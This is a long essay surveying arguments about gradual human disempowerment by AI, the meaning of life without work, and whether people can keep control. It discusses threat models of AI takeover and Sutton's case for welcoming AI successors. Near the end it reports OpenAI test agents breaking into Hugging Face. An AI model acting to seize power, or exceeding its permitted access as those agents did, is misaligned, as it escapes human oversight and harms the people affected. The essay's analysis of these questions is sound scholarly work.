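Governments depend on people to pay taxes, use force, and carry out the law. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to build schools, because educated people earn more. A government that wants to shoot demonstrators needs soldiers willing to do it, and soldiers may refuse if they have relatives in the crowd. Even a totalitarian ruler needs human guards. Officials and judges can use their discretion when they apply laws, but a legal code that AI drafts and interprets might become so intricate that citizens need AI to read it.

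Dean Ball, who works on long-run policy at OpenAI, makes the same case from political theory in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), an essay that gives his own views, not the company's. He cites the philosopher David Hume's observation that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. Ball says a state's monopoly on force has always depended on people willing to serve and other people willing to pay them. Autonomous weapons could replace those who serve, and data-centre revenue could replace the money the others pay. The public might then have only a small seat at the negotiating table, "or perhaps none at all."

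Suppose a government collects 1,000 a year, 800 of it from taxes on wages. If a tenth of workers, earning average pay, strike for the year, the government loses 80, or 8 per cent of its revenue, which is enough to make it want to negotiate. Now suppose that automation leaves total revenue at 1,000, but only 50 comes from taxes on wages and AI companies pay most of the rest. The same strike then costs the government 5, or half of one per cent. Even if every worker went on strike, it would lose 50, which is less than the 80 it would have lost from a tenth of them before automation.

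Strikes can do far more damage than the loss of the strikers' income tax. When train drivers stop work, for example, commuters can't get to the office. But that damage also shrinks if machines drive the trains and do the office work.

Duvenaud uses examples to argue that being needed has given people influence. He repeats an account from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, in which Prussia began to educate its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets beat armies of knights and badly armed peasants, and musketeers needed schooling. The elites disliked the idea but gave way because of the competition. Duvenaud reasons that competition could also take away the power it gave people. He thinks Canada ended its Covid lockdowns sooner than health officials wished because the economy needed workers. He also notes that when New Brunswick closed its woods in 2025 because of the fire risk, it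 stopped people from going for walks but let industry continue.

These are anecdotes, and the first describes only one of several possible causes of mass schooling. Being needed has also failed to protect people from terrible treatment. Plantation owners could not have grown cotton without enslaved workers, but the workers gained no influence from this because they could not refuse to work. Being needed seems to give people power only when they can withhold what others need from them, which takes legal rights, or at least enough people with the courage to refuse. Duvenaud says that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", but his limit still allows for very bad lives, since he mentions Cambodia, where perhaps a fifth of the population or more died under the Khmer Rouge.

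### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can spread harm to one another as readily as they can keep one another in check. Voters can tax AI companies that grow too rich, and newspapers can criticize a government that behaves badly. But tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence both governments and public attitudes to smoking. A company that replaces its staff with AI will likewise have money to spend on persuading politicians and the public that this is a good thing, and if it succeeds it will have more money to spend.

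Solving one problem can also make another worse. Suppose the government in the invented example pays its citizens 400 a year in total, so that nobody goes hungry. The tenth of the population that strikes receives 40 of that. Their strike costs the government only 5, while they could lose all 40 if it stopped their payments. The payments solve the income problem but give the government a power over the strikers that no employer or tax office had before. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content would have to decide what counts as manipulation, which gives officials a new power over what citizens read.

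This is probably the most original part of "Gradual Disempowerment", and it makes the remedies hard to choose. The paper suggests measuring how many decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of important ones, taxing AI revenue, and giving people better ways to vote and bargain. It describes limits on AI as mostly stopgaps. Firms have a strong reason to get round a rule that costs them a lot of profit, and a country that is alone in keeping such a rule may fall behind the others. The paper also says that nobody, including its authors, has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

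### Why obedient machines would not prevent it

Most AI safety research aims at alignment, but Kulveit and colleagues think people would not be safe even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A firm might ask its AI to cut costs, a ministry might ask for shorter queues, and a lonely man might ask for someone patient to talk to. Even if every request is met and no single system does anything wrong, the public can, without anyone having asked for it, lose influence over firms and ministries.

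Duvenaud compares this with people who make videos. Many would prefer to make long, educational videos, but viewers click on short, silly ones, so those who keep making long ones lose their audience. Giving each of them a perfectly loyal AI wouldn't change which videos make money.

People's influence could also depend on whom the AI obeys. A government could keep systems that carry out any order, while the versions sold to citizens refused to help organise an effective protest. Duvenaud says he would be less afraid of a machine government that still needed people than of a human government that didn't need them. Obedient AI would also make a human dictator's job easier. A general with a robot army would need only its passwords to seize power, whereas today he must persuade many officers and soldiers to go along with him.

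Duvenaud thinks the gradual process will most likely end suddenly, in either a coup or a takeover by AI that turns out not to be aligned. The gradual stage would matter mainly because it removed the people who could have refused to go along.

### Kings and oil

Duvenaud suggests that even the people who own the AI companies might lose their influence. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he compared them to kings, who once owned everything and held absolute power but became figureheads with "very little room to manoeuvre" and a small share of their country's wealth. If humanity owned a vast machine economy without understanding or running it, its ownership might be just as ceremonial.

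English history supports Duvenaud up to a point. Kings had to ask Parliament for taxes, and over the centuries Parliament demanded power in return. Influence went to those who could supply what the king needed, much as the theory would predict. But a figurehead can live very well, as Charles III does. If people can expect a future like his, rather than execution like Charles I, losing power would harm them much less than Duvenaud fears.

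Duvenaud's other comparison is with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but still missed most of the new wealth from industry. They missed it because they owned land rather than industry, so the comparison fits people who own shares in AI companies less well than it fits everyone else. When Duvenaud gave the interview, an ordinary saver who was sure that AI would change the world could not buy shares in Anthropic or xAI, because neither sold them to the public.

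In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine base their argument on a comparison with oil. Political scientists use the term *rentier state* for a country that lives mainly on income from a resource instead of taxes on its people. Many such countries have high national incomes but poor living conditions, because a ruler who can sell oil needs a road from the well to the port but gains little from a literate population. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies even less reason to invest in people. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to work the pumps and protect them. AI would keep improving, and it could do those jobs too.

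They also say a sign that the curse is taking hold would be other governments coming to rely more on AI for tax revenue, as Saudi Arabia relies on oil. Saudi Arabia gets about three-quarters of its revenue from oil. In 2022, company taxes of all kinds supplied 11.5 per cent of the revenue of the average government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

But oil states differ widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head between 1995 and 2014, a little over 8,000 dollars a year, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the money. Norway put its oil income into a fund now worth more than 300,000 dollars for each citizen, and it remains one of the freest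 countries in the world.

Drago and Laine offer an explanation for each success. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Oman's rulers built clinics and schools partly because they feared revolt, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless. If they are right about Oman, the worry is that AI could remove an autocrat's main reason to behave well. Their explanation of Norway is more encouraging than they make it sound, because it implies that people who build good institutions while they are still needed may keep the benefit afterwards, and many countries already have such institutions. But Norway is not a full test, because its government gets only about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and still needs Norwegians to work.

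### Votes, shares and loyal advisers

The tenth who strike in the invented example would still cast a tenth of the votes. Retired people show that voters can have considerable influence without working, since governments get little work from people over eighty but seldom dare to cut their pensions. This is a fair counterexample, but workers may also want to protect pensions, because they have retired parents and expect to draw pensions themselves, and no country has yet had its whole population stop working.

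Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but decide less. Ministers may ask AI which law to pass, how to word it and what the existing law means. Ball also thinks people can lose power while still voting as usual. Duvenaud predicts that candidates will promise to protect jobs, win, and then find no workable way to do it. He also thinks that if 30 or 40 per cent of people had no work and depended on whatever income the government chose to pay them, many would become full-time activists, helped by AI, and could overwhelm the government. He expects that a government of any party would restrict protest just to keep functioning.

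On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin saw a tension in this, since people with plenty of time, some wealth and clever assistants don't sound powerless. Duvenaud replied that their effectiveness is what would provoke the crackdown. His reply works only if governments face such fierce competition from abroad that they can't tolerate a politically active public, and Wiblin doubted that they would. There is little research on this point. At a conference that Duvenaud helped to organise in 2025, one speaker argued that competition between states reduces what they spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant answered with a mathematical model in which two rival powers settle into spending a lot on it. A contest between the United States and China might be closer to the two-power model, but nobody has tested either account on a world with advanced AI.

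Another difficulty for the theory is that shareholders have kept power for generations without being needed. A company that sold its shares in 1990 and spent the money long ago no longer needs its shareholders, but it still answers to them because the law lets them replace the directors. Duvenaud replies that property rights protect people only as well as the state enforces them, and that those who run the machine economy may come to see its human owners as "meddlesome parasites". He calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story and concedes that people might go on collecting a small share forever. But most people own few shares or none, so even secure property rights would protect the majority only if governments spread the ownership first.

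Duvenaud regards loyal AI advisers as the biggest reason for hope. They could warn people early that they were losing influence and help them organise. But he doubts how much this would help, because people can see a disaster coming and still fail to stop it together, as many did before the First World War, and those in power may not let the public have advisers that are loyal to the public. He also says that people have a lot of influence now but coordinate badly, and that AI will probably make coordination easier while their influence declines. The outcome may depend on whether they strike a lasting bargain while they still have enough influence to bargain with.

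*The Intelligence Curse* proposes developing technology that keeps people relevant for longer. Workshop Labs, a company linked to the essays and advised by Duvenaud, plans to train a personal AI on each customer's own knowledge and let the customer collect the wages it earns. Duvenaud thinks this could keep people relevant for a while. But he also thinks that the value of such knowledge will eventually fall towards zero, and that if people rush to copy themselves, they might become irrelevant sooner.

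### Whether it would be bad

Some people accept that humanity will lose power and don't mind. In one version of the case, which Wiblin put to Duvenaud, AI systems might come to have experiences and preferences, and people might still use them as tools forever. People who care about the welfare of all minds could then prefer the AIs to have some power, just as they would want power for any other group that its masters ignored.

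Duvenaud's main answer is that giving up control is an odd way to reach a good future. If a future run by AI would be wonderful, people who kept control could recognize that and bring it about. If they instead lose control through competition, the fastest-growing systems will win, and growing fast doesn't make a system kind to people or to other AIs. He accepts that machines may eventually make most decisions, provided that people would approve of the results if asked.

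Duvenaud is less convincing about moral progress. It seems lucky that people a thousand years ago could not fix their values permanently, and our descendants may likewise be glad that we couldn't. Duvenaud calls this apparent progress an optical illusion. We measure the past by our own standards, so it looks steadily worse the further back we look, and a future that drifted away from those standards would look worse to us too. That holds if morality is only a matter of what people happen to value, as he believes. Wiblin replied that if there are moral facts to discover, as there are in physics, then fixing today's views could preserve our mistakes. Duvenaud answered that systems bred by competition would have no reason to care about those facts either. This is a better argument because it doesn't depend on his theory of ethics.

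The disagreement greatly affects how alarming the forecast is. Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. He defines doom as the loss of almost everything he values, by any route, including a future in which interesting machines have replaced his family. He says his figure would be only 5 or 10 per cent if he counted a flourishing world of competing machines as a good outcome.

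## The view that people can live well without being needed

Many people who are relaxed about irrelevance ask what anyone would be missing in a future where everyone is rich, safe and free but nobody needs them. The British economist John Maynard Keynes asked much the same question during a slump, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, and that the struggle for subsistence could be over by then if there were no great wars and no great rise in population. He thought people could get enough food and warmth, though they could never fully satisfy their desire to be ahead of their neighbours. Once the struggle for subsistence was over, they would face humanity's "permanent problem" of how to use their freedom well.

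Keynes dreaded a future in which people no longer had to work for a living. He thought people had evolved to struggle for survival, and that without the struggle they might suffer a general "nervous breakdown". He already saw one in well-off wives who no longer had to cook or mend and could find nothing they liked better. He thought most of the idle rich had also failed badly at leisure, but they had "no associations or duties or ties", and he expected others to do better with practice. Meanwhile, he proposed sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts, or fifteen hours a week. He also hoped people would stop living for the future. A "purposive" man, he wrote, doesn't love his cat, only his cat's kittens, and in truth only the kittens' kittens. People whose work is no longer useful are at least free to enjoy things for their own sake.

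The economy grew roughly as Keynes predicted, but the fifteen-hour week he expected never arrived. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom guesses that working time has fallen by about a quarter. He says people took most of the gains as consumption, much of it meant to outdo one another, as when a billionaire wants a longer yacht because a rival has built one. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* points instead to distribution, since the well-off have seized most of the productivity gains since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. On either account, people kept working partly because somebody would still pay them. If AI does every job better and more cheaply, people who want more won't be able to earn it by working.

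### Games in Utopia

In *The Grasshopper*, the philosopher Bernard Suits (1978) thought that people with nothing left to do would play games, and that this would be the best life possible. Aesop's grasshopper plays when he should be working, and dies as a result. Suits presents the same choice as a triumph (The Marginalian, 2026). His Grasshopper also defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", although Ludwig Wittgenstein had thought that games could not be defined.

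A golfer wants to get the ball in the hole. She could carry it there, but she accepts the rule against that because without such rules there would be no golf. She needs an obstacle, but she doesn't need anyone else to want the ball in the hole. She isn't really playing if she breaks the rules to get the ball in, as a cheat does, or follows them without caring whether it goes in, as a trifler does.

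In the Utopia the Grasshopper describes, machines provide everything people want and have the answer to every scientific question. One man likes building houses, although he could have one just by asking. Another likes solving scientific problems, and refuses to look up the answers for the same reason people doing a crossword don't turn to the solutions. Both men are playing games, even if they wouldn't call it that.

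The Grasshopper also foresees how this Utopia might end. Its inhabitants realise that they are only playing, and many can't bear it. They persuade themselves that man-made houses are better than machine-made ones and that solved problems still need solving, and eventually they outlaw the machines. Building a house is as hard after this discovery as before, so the builders have lost only the belief that they were doing more than playing. Suits had no evidence about whether most people need that belief, but if they do, games will not be enough for them.

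### Danaher's retreat

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher, who teaches law in Galway, writes that "human obsolescence is imminent" and calls it a reason for optimism. He thinks people should welcome the end of paid work. In a chapter from the same year, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, he argues that taking a job usually makes sense for each person, but when everyone does it the result is bad for most of them. He says employers dominate their staff, contracts grow less secure, and people spend much of their free time staying employable.

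He takes the main difficulty with his own view seriously. Any technology that could end drudgery would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, among the things people would most like to do with their freedom. He also warns that automation may make the world harder for people to understand, capture their attention, manipulate and dominate them, and turn them from agents who change things into passive recipients of well-being.

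One response is to merge people with machines so that they can keep up. Danaher calls this the cyborg utopia and has doubts about it, because nobody knows whether engineers could build the technology in time, and the enhanced humans might go back to work. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people leave discovery and production to the machines and spend their lives on friends, family and games. It doesn't require a virtual reality headset, and the skills and friendships that people develop in it are real. By a game he means roughly what Suits meant, with the added condition that it serves no larger purpose.

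Danaher's best argument is that craftspeople could do better work if they didn't need to sell it, because that need makes them hurry and compromise. Nobody needs a blacksmith to forge a sword by hand, for example, and forging would already be a game if some smiths didn't do it for money. Critics say that players would chase fame instead. Danaher accepts this, but he thinks that chasing fame alone would distort their work less than chasing both fame and money.

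Danaher also borrows from Hannah Arendt, who ranked the labour of keeping alive below the making of lasting things, and both below "action", which means starting something new among other people. He thinks games would leave room for action. This is less convincing, as he half admits, because action for Arendt was above all political. Citizens who found a republic change the world they share, while players of a game, by Danaher's own definition, change little outside it.

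### Shallow and deep redundancy

Danaher's blacksmith still has to practise. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) considers a world where even that is unnecessary, which Bostrom calls "post-instrumental" because no practical purpose requires human effort. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains the book's central distinction in a review. A person suffers *shallow redundancy* when machines can do her job, and *deep redundancy* when they can also do whatever she would have done for herself. A woman who loses her job and takes up running and French is redundant only in the shallow sense. If tiny robots can condition her muscles while she sleeps and an AI can write French into her brain, she no longer needs to run or study.

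Bostrom recommends a "leisure culture" for shallow redundancy, in which schools would prepare children for conversation, sport, art and enjoying nature as carefully as they now prepare them for jobs. He considers deep redundancy a much harder problem. He told Clearer Thinking that practical necessities hold a human life in shape as an exoskeleton holds an insect together, and that without them people might become "contented pleasure blobs".

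Bostrom thinks five sources of value could survive, which The Independent reports under his own name for them, "five rings of defence":

- Pleasure is the simplest, and he thinks people who sneer at it might change their minds if they tried the kinds that advanced technology could offer.
- Experience can also have rich content, as when someone enjoys understanding a proof or looking at a mountain.
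- People can do things for their own sake, such as dancing.
- They can give themselves an artificial purpose, which is a goal with a rule against shortcuts, as in golf.
- They can also have reasons that come from other people and shared traditions. Bostrom calls this sociocultural entanglement.

Entanglement is the most interesting of these because it means people are still needed. A bride who asks her oldest friend to give a speech doesn't want an AI to write a better one. A family that sends robots to perform its grandmother's rituals hasn't kept up her tradition. Bostrom also expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honouring ancestors or giving a life a beautiful shape, once urgent problems no longer take up their attention. He compares these values to stars, which are always in the sky but can't be seen until the sun sets.

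A girl who wants her father at the school play wants him in particular, and no other adult will do. Other versions of this kind of need look contrived. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander describes one that he rightly finds a little gimmicky, in which a person pledges to be sad unless somebody else climbs Everest, so that the climber has a real reason to go. The greater danger is that people may come to prefer machines even where they now want a particular person. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, mentioned a friend who would still rather tell her troubles to him than to an AI, but who no longer feels that way about all her friends.

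Bostrom's account of meaning is less complete. According to one leading theory, by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which redundant people couldn't do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but complains that Bostrom neither defends it against rival theories nor explains how much pleasure would make up for how much lost meaning. The complaint is fair, because without such a comparison nobody can tell whether the people in his utopia gain more than they lose.

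### What laboratory leaders say

Dario Amodei writes in his optimistic 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this doesn't seem to bother them much. He can spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster without caring that somebody else is far quicker. He thinks meaning comes mostly from other people, and that someone could still spend years on a very difficult project that an AI could do better. He suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought a life without hunting was empty. He admits that he has no clear answers, but he expects giving people an income to be harder than giving them meaning.

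Amodei is more pessimistic about jobs in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He had argued in his earlier essay that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, people would become more productive at the other 10 per cent and almost everyone would stay employed for a while. He now thinks such an easy adjustment is unlikely, because companies find out what their models can't do and train the next ones to do it, often within months. He fears that people of lower intellectual ability could form an unemployed or badly paid underclass. If he is right, many people will have to find meaning outside work sooner than his earlier essay implied, and with less money. His bicycle ride is also a day off from a very important job, and a ride may feel different to someone who has no job.

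Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects people to keep having jobs of a kind. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he predicts that in the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs. He hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now will look very fake to us, and he has no doubt that the people doing them will find them important. But the farmer would be wrong about an accountant, whose clients need their accounts. If the jobs of the future really are fake, the people who find them important will be making the same mistake as the house-builders in the Grasshopper's Utopia.

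### Welcoming a successor

All these writers want people's own lives to go well. The computer scientist Richard Sutton goes much further. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. In a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, he said people should prepare for AI to succeed them and shouldn't resist it. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, he argued that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole or could make it follow a single plan. He also said that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

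Even if all of that is true, it shows only that succession is likely. Everybody grows old, but few people conclude from this that ageing is good. Sutton welcomes AI successors because people could regard them as their offspring and be proud of them, an idea already in the title of the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). This argument has some force, since parents often hope their children will surpass them, and it would be odd to insist that the most valuable beings in the universe must always belong to one species.

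But parents don't usually expect their children to throw them out of the house, and they are proud of children who have lives of their own. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a civilisation full of technical marvels but with no conscious beings to enjoy them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. If AI successors weren't conscious, there would be nobody to inherit the world. If they could feel, and treated people decently, succession would be much easier to accept. Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee either, so anyone who shares Sutton's hopes still has reason to care which machines come next and how they come to power.

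### A cure that takes a minute

There are three objections to the milder view that people could live well alongside the machines: that nothing people did would be a real achievement, that they wouldn't be free, and that comfort would make them incapable of choosing. Suppose a biochemist wants to spend nine years looking for a cure for a muscle-wasting disease, and an AI system could find one in a minute.

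If nobody has asked the system for the cure, patients are dying while the biochemist works, and she ought to ask it herself. Danaher makes the same point with self-driving cars. If they were much safer than human drivers, a person who insisted on driving would endanger others for his own enjoyment. Once the system has found the cure and the patients have recovered, the biochemist can still work on the problem only if she promises herself not to read the answer, which makes her research a game.

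In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm argue that a worker achieves something when her own effort and skill bring about a valuable result. When machines supply most of the skill, the result may be good, but no person deserves much credit for it. Danaher and Nyholm call this an achievement gap, the reverse of the better-known responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody is clearly to blame. The term describes part of what the biochemist has lost, though her case is a little different. She supplies all the effort and skill herself, but her result adds nothing because every patient already has the cure.

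One reply is that people admire many feats that add nothing. Astral Codex Ten points out that a helicopter can take a tourist up Everest, and nobody thinks less of those who climb it. Kirkus Reviews repeats Bostrom's remark that more people cheer a football goal than the end of a disease. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, working largely alone, rediscovered many results that Europeans had published, and mathematicians count this as a sign of his genius. But Ramanujan didn't know that others had got there first, and climbers were never trying to be useful. The biochemist was trying to help sick people, which she can't do by playing a game.

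Her loss is real, but she couldn't decently ask the patients to stay ill to prevent it. She is like a man who runs to save a drowning child and finds that somebody has already pulled the child out. He may be a little disappointed that he wasn't the rescuer, but if he is much more disappointed than relieved, the child's safety wasn't his reason for running. The objection is a good one against the claim that nothing would change for people like her, but a poor reason to think that the world has become worse or that she couldn't be happy in it.

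### Living at somebody's discretion

Her flat, her laboratory and her chemicals also come from an economy that doesn't need her. Under the republican theory of liberty, this could make her unfree even if she gets everything she asks for. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree if anyone has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if they never use it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because he can go where he likes only as long as his master lets him.

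One arrangement Amodei suggested in 2024 comes close to this. AI systems might run a capitalist economy and give people huge amounts of resources, based on the systems' judgement of what it made sense to reward in humans, which would ultimately derive from human values. He offered this as one of several possibilities and warned that all of them had problems. Suppose the systems reward patience and give the biochemist a generous grant. If they later conclude that gardening would do her more good, they can stop supplying her chemicals. She would therefore have a reason to learn what the systems reward and describe her experiments to match.

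Danaher would answer that workers already live this way, since they must please their bosses and clients, and that an unconditional income would free them from having to. He is right about bad bosses, but a worker can change employers as long as somebody else needs her skills, whereas the biochemist has nowhere to go if a single system provides for everyone.

A better reply is that people can depend on others without being at their mercy. A retired teacher lives entirely on her pension, but an official who dislikes her can't stop it, because she could take him to court. She is free because of her rights, not her usefulness. The biochemist could likewise have a legal right to an income and laboratory space, and a choice of several independent providers. That would meet Pettit's objection as long as someone could make the providers obey the courts. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could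 do this once nobody needed them. So it seems that people could live well *and freely* without being needed only if they kept a good deal of political power, and neither Keynes nor Suits explains how they would keep it.

### The answer on the next page

Even if the biochemist's rights are secure, she could ask the system for the cure on any day of the nine years. After a failed experiment in the fourth year, she may well do so. She could order the system to keep the cure from her, but she could also cancel the order. Bostrom briefly suggests places where machines would not rescue people, so that a climber who fell would really die. Astral Codex Ten calls these "utopia-free zones" and asks what should happen to a man who lies in a crevasse and shouts that he has changed his mind. If rescuers come, the zone was never quite real, but if they don't, they let him die for a decision he regrets.

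The worry is greater for people who never begin. The biochemist learned to persist when other people still depended on her results. Her grandchildren may grow up with machines that remove every difficulty as soon as the children complain. They might keep all their rights and gradually lose the ability to use them, as Vashti did in her underground room. Vallor's point that people acquire virtues by practising them applies to perseverance as well as moral judgement. People who never learn to persevere might not even be able to play Suits's games properly, because a game takes some willingness to do things the hard way.

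Danaher responds to the fear that people without work will become idle by citing basic-income experiments, in which people who received money without conditions put effort into improving themselves and their families. But they had grown up in a world of work and still lived among workers, and Danaher admits that nobody can yet run the experiment in a world without work. His bolder reply, taken from the philosopher Brian O'Connor, is that an idle person may be freer than a busy one because she does what she wants instead of what the market demands. That answers critics who simply disapprove of idleness, but not the concern that she may have lost the ability to want anything difficult.

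Childhood is a more encouraging comparison. Most children in rich countries reach eighteen without anybody having depended on their work, yet many have learned to play the violin or to accept losing at football. They learned because parents and teachers expected it and friends were doing it too. In Bostrom's leisure culture, adults would do the same for one another throughout their lives. This might fail, and studies of unemployed people are only a rough guide to its chances, because unemployed people usually lose income and standing along with their work. But it would supply the duties and ties that Keynes's unhappy rich lacked. If the biochemist works on her cure with three friends who have also promised not to look at the answer, she has a reason not to look that no machine can take away, because her friends would mind if she did.

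## The view that people can stay in charge

If people who are no longer needed can live freely only by keeping political power, it matters a great deal whether they can keep it. Some who think they can predict that AI will spread slowly through the economy and that people will manage it as it spreads. Others are less sure of this prediction and ask people to choose to keep control, even where machines would do better without them.

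### Decades rather than months

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should keep control of it, and that doing so requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough. The word doesn't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

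The essay, which also appeared in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, divides progress into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference use programming as an example. Language models were the invention, and a code editor with built-in AI was the product. Individuals then began making simple apps with it, and in the last stage people might have software made for them alone. A laboratory can finish the first stage quickly, but the later ones depend on how fast people and organisations change their habits.

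Medicine and criminal justice are especially slow to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts whether a person will, for example, commit a crime or become seriously ill, to help officials or doctors decide what to do. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complicated models fail in ways their makers don't foresee. The health-records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and it did well in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions in testing were partly based on diagnoses doctors had already made.

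Even where nobody's life is at stake, people use AI less than headlines suggest. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do more and more tasks over the coming decades, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it. Some medical uses already look like this. Social Europe's *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* describes a 2026 randomised trial with 70 clinicians, in which a second opinion from AI raised the accuracy of their diagnoses from 75 to 82 per cent while the doctors kept responsibility. American regulators have also cleared a system whose agents adjust medication and order laboratory tests under a physician's oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #175* (July 2026) reported the clearance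 and included a reader's hopeful prediction that in ten years it will seem absurd that a doctor had to be present just to renew a prescription. If the reader is right, the oversight in this example is temporary, and the job of controlling AI may shrink as other jobs do.

### What the authors have changed

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) corrected some impressions their earlier essay had left. They would have preferred to call it "AI as Technology", but doubted that this title would set it apart from the belief in superintelligence. They also wished they had said more clearly that resilience, the ability to adapt to harms nobody predicted, matters for diffuse problems as well as catastrophes. Chatbot companions and cases of "AI psychosis" had surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people predicted had not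 happened.

In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview in Persuasion, Narayanan still expected the big effects of AI to take decades. But he and Sayash Kapoor have reduced their thesis to its core. They argue that AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, so people can intervene at many points between the laboratory and the public. They also argue that the limits on an AI system's power mostly lie outside the system and should stay there, so it can't remove them by improving itself. For example, rewriting its own code would not give it a licence to practise medicine.

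They describe this as a very weak claim, one that some readers find almost tautological. It is easier to accept than the original claim but harder to test. The 2025 essay tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, whereas the core of the guide doesn't depend on any specific effect. The guide also says that parts of the framework may need revising once AI is far more advanced, which is the period that people who fear irrelevance mainly worry about.

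### The forecast in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, shows where they think events have supported them. In June 2026 they wrote that AI had not replaced software engineers and would not. In August they wrote, based on two case studies, that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. An independent observer agrees with them about adoption. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), remarks made that November to a meeting of American intellectual historians, describes people as taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

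Other events of 2026 fit the forecast less well. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents and had not sold them, so the harm came during development, before the stage at which Narayanan and Kapoor say risks become real. They could reply that connecting agents to the outside world is a kind of deployment, and that isolating tests better is the sort of external limit they recommend. That seems right, but it means governments and the public cannot wait for a product launch before intervening.

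Slow adoption also protects people only when something slows the user down. Regulators, lawyers and a purchasing department slow a hospital down, but the hacker who used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites in October had none of these. Mathematics also has few such obstacles, since a proof is useful as soon as somebody has checked it. According to Zvi, in *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open mathematical problems in a single week that month, after an average of about three hours' computing on each. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who never said that invention would be slow everywhere, but it does suggest that their timeline of decades applies to hospitals and courts better than to hackers and mathematicians.

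Their prediction that people will work at controlling AI has drawn the most direct criticism. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, says he has never heard a good reason why AI could not also manage other AIs. A company could automate a manager's work by paying enough managers to record themselves doing it and training the next model on the recordings. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if AI systems will be able to replace people in most kinds of work after a few decades, the forecast only postpones the question, and "normal" is the wrong word.

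The forecast has two defences against this. The first is that such recordings may not be enough. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses what would follow if nobody can develop human-level AI "in an Ivory Tower". If systems have to learn from years of use in real workplaces, slow adoption would slow invention as well. The second is that people may supervise AI that is more skilled than they are, because somebody has to answer for the result. A surgeon who makes a fatal mistake can lose her licence or go to prison, and neither punishment means much to a program. This is the better defence, because it doesn't depend on AI staying worse at anything. But people are answerable because of laws and customs, which competitors may press governments to relax, so the forecast eventually depends on whether people choose to keep them.

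### Ball's silent consensus

Dean Ball of OpenAI presented that choice in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. OpenAI published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus*, noting that the views were his own. He asks his audience to imagine a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate contracts, decide where to invest and run the factories, all better than human competitors, even those who use AI. If people only slow the company down, competition gives its owners and managers a strong reason to take their "hands off the wheel", much as Kulveit and colleagues expect. If this happens throughout the world economy, people lose their primacy over commerce.

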